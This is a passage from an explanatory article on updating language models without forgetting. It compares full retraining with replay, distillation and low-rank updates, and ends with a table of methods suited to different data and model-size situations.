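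OpenAI then trained a new network from scratch with the final design. This took two months, and the new network won more than 98% of its games against the old one. Repeatedly changing the old network had saved time during development but had apparently left it well short of what the same design could achieve. Neither network was distilled, so even perfect distillation might not make a repeatedly updated model as good as a retrained one.

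Nvidia has documented the compression step in its Minitron work. OpenAI used replay for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Hou and colleagues note that OpenAI mixed pretraining data into the reinforcement learning because learning people's preferences had weakened some of the model's other abilities.

### Choosing a method by situation

The case for expanding a model and then distilling it is strongest when the final model must stay the original size, the developer has the old data or a good sample of it, and ordinary training with replay doesn't learn the new material well enough. The developer can check the last condition before distilling by training the expanded model and comparing it with the original model fine-tuned on the same data. If the expanded model isn't clearly better, there is no gain to preserve by distilling it.

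The table lists the methods that the evidence favours trying first. The results come from different models and tests, so they are a guide for choosing trial runs.

| Old data | Model size | Updates | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Fixed | Few | Continued training with about 25% replay; a cycle if the expanded model is clearly better | The network may be too small for old and new material |
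| Available | Fixed | Many | Replay, with full retraining from time to time | Losses build up between retrainings |
| Available | Can grow | Few | A larger model, also with about 25% replay | Every answer costs more |
| Available | Can grow | Many | Replay with a small added module per update | Storage grows, and old modules can add noise |
| Unavailable | Fixed | Few | Low-rank updates merged into selected layers; self-distillation for models of 7 billion parameters or more | The model may learn too little |
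| Unavailable | Fixed | Many | Retrieval for facts; new skills collected into a few larger updates | Failed searches, and forgetting with each new skill |
| Unavailable | Can grow | Few | A separate low-rank module for each update | The system may choose the wrong module |
| Unavailable | Can grow | Many | Sparse memory updates, if the model has memory layers; otherwise retrieval | Adding memory layers later damages the model |
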